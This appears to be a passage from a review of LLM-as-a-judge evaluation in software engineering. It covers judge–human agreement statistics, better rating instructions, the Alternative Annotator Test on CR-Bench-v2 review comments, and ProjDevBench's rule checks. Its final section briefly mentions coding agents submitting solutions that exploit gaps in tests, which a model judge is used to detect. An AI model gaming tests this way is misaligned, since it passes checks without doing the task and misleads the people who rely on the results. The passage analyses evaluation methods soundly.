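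These kappas are low partly because people rated the Python code from 0 to 4, and an ordinary kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. SWE-Judge's correlations with a combined score from all the raters were 0.60 to 0.71 for the short answers and 0.70 to 0.84 for the game cards. These figures are higher partly because the ratings were combined, as in Mokhova and colleagues' comparison.

A model can agree with engineers more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each engineer is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two engineers will agree on 68 percent of the items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 80 percent. A judge that shared a bias with all the engineers could also exceed their agreement with each other, so the comparison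 does not distinguish accuracy from shared error.

On the patches, SWE-Judge's correlation with the developers' combined verdict was 0.775 with a selected team of methods, but 0.61 when it averaged all of them. Using it on a new kind of task therefore still requires a few human labels to choose the team, and ten noisy labels may lead to the wrong choice.

Zhou and colleagues also compared SWE-Judge with test results, which is closer to measuring accuracy. Its average correlation with whether the code passed ranged from 0.58 for Go to 0.75 for Python on introductory problems, and was 0.43 on competition problems.

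### Better instructions and better reference labels

SWE-Judge did worst on the summaries, where people barely agreed with one another either. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had considered using the same ratings to test other models, but decided against it after finding that agreement on whether a summary covered the important content had an alpha of about 0.2.

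The researchers instead collected new ratings from nine people with master's degrees in computing. Each of the 1,163 summaries received three ratings, and written instructions defined each score from 1 to 5. For ease of understanding, for example, a 5 meant that a reader needed no specialist knowledge, and a 3 meant that the summary was easy only for developers who had worked with the system. Alpha for content rose to 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, but for conciseness it was only 0.58 and 0.57.

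Crupi and colleagues credit the higher alpha to the instructions, which may well have helped. But the earlier ratings came from 226 developers and covered summaries by older tools, and some of those summaries contained placeholders for unknown words. The new summaries came from people and from models of very different sizes, so their quality may have varied more. Clear differences in quality raise alpha even with the same instructions.

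For code, Crupi and colleagues used tests as the reference, and they had to clean those up too. From the 460 problems in an existing benchmark, they removed 59 because the supplied solution failed its own tests, nine because the tests accepted an empty function, and 18 because the tests accepted a function that only returned a fixed value such as zero. If the nine had stayed in, a judge that correctly rejected an empty function would have been marked wrong.

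Even with the better reference, GPT-4-turbo, the best judge they tried, accepted half of the incorrect programs. It had no correct solution to compare them with. SWE-Judge usually has one, as did the developers in Le and colleagues' study, and having one makes both people and models look better than they would in an ordinary code review.

### Can a model stand in for one of the engineers?

Some companies use AI agents to review proposed changes, and the agents' comments need judging too. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, collected pull requests that had introduced a known bug and had agents review them. Each comment was then labelled as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or being noise.

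Two software engineers and a technical director labelled 60 comments by an agent based on GPT-5.2. Any two of them gave the same label to between 48 and 75 percent of the comments, depending on the pair. One comment on a Django change warned that the new code would fail on Python versions older than 2.7. Its recorded label is "noise", but a reviewer who thought the project might still support those versions could reasonably label it a "valid suggestion".

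Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of the three experts on 71.7 percent of the comments, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 59 to 81 percent. This is near the top of the range of agreement between two experts, but a majority is easier to match than an individual. The model agreed with all three experts on only 28 percent of the comments.

To make a fairer comparison, Pereira and colleagues used the Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025. It works as follows:

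1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each comment, check whether that expert's label or the model's better matches the labels of the other two. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Subtract an allowance, called ε, from the expert's share of successes, because the expert's time costs more than the model's.
4. If the model's share is higher than the reduced figure by more than chance would explain, the model wins against that expert.
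5. Repeat this for every expert. A model that wins against at least half of them passes.

Suppose the expert does at least as well as the model on 90 percent of the comments, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70 percent. With an ε of 0.1, the model needs more than 80 percent, so it loses. With an ε of 0.3, it needs only more than 60 percent, and can win if there are enough comments.

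Claude beat none of the three experts when ε was 0.2 or lower, two when it was 0.3, and all three when it was 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that substituting the model for experts is justified when ε, the weight given to the cost of expert labelling, is at least 0.3. The result therefore depends on how much accuracy a team will give up to save money, which cannot be determined from the experiment. The result does not show that the model labels comments as well as an expert.

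They also argue that 60 comments were enough, because the results for random subsets levelled off at about 50. But two subsets of 50 drawn from the same 60 comments share at least 40, so their results would be similar even if 60 new comments gave a different answer.

The test covered only one judge, and results can vary widely between judges. On the same comments from a GPT-5-mini agent, GPT-5.4 labeled 95.5 percent useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6 percent. The judges differed much less on how often the agent found the known bug, at 25.9, 21.3 and 23.0 percent respectively. They had a description of the bug to check for, but no comparable definition of a useful comment. They were instructed to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful.

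### Rules that need no judge

Some requirements are explicit enough to check without a person or a model. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 projects to build. Software tests determine 80 percent of the score, and a code review determines the other 20 percent. In the review, scripts check for explicit violations, such as the use of a forbidden library, and a language model checks for subtler ones, such as a solution that exploits a gap in the tests.

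Two engineers who know that a library is forbidden should seldom disagree about whether a program uses it, and a script will give the same answer every time. They can more easily disagree about whether a solution exploits the tests or takes a sensible shortcut. Using scripts to check the explicit rules leaves the model judge with fewer decisions, but engineers' labels are likely to be least reliable as a reference for the decisions that remain.
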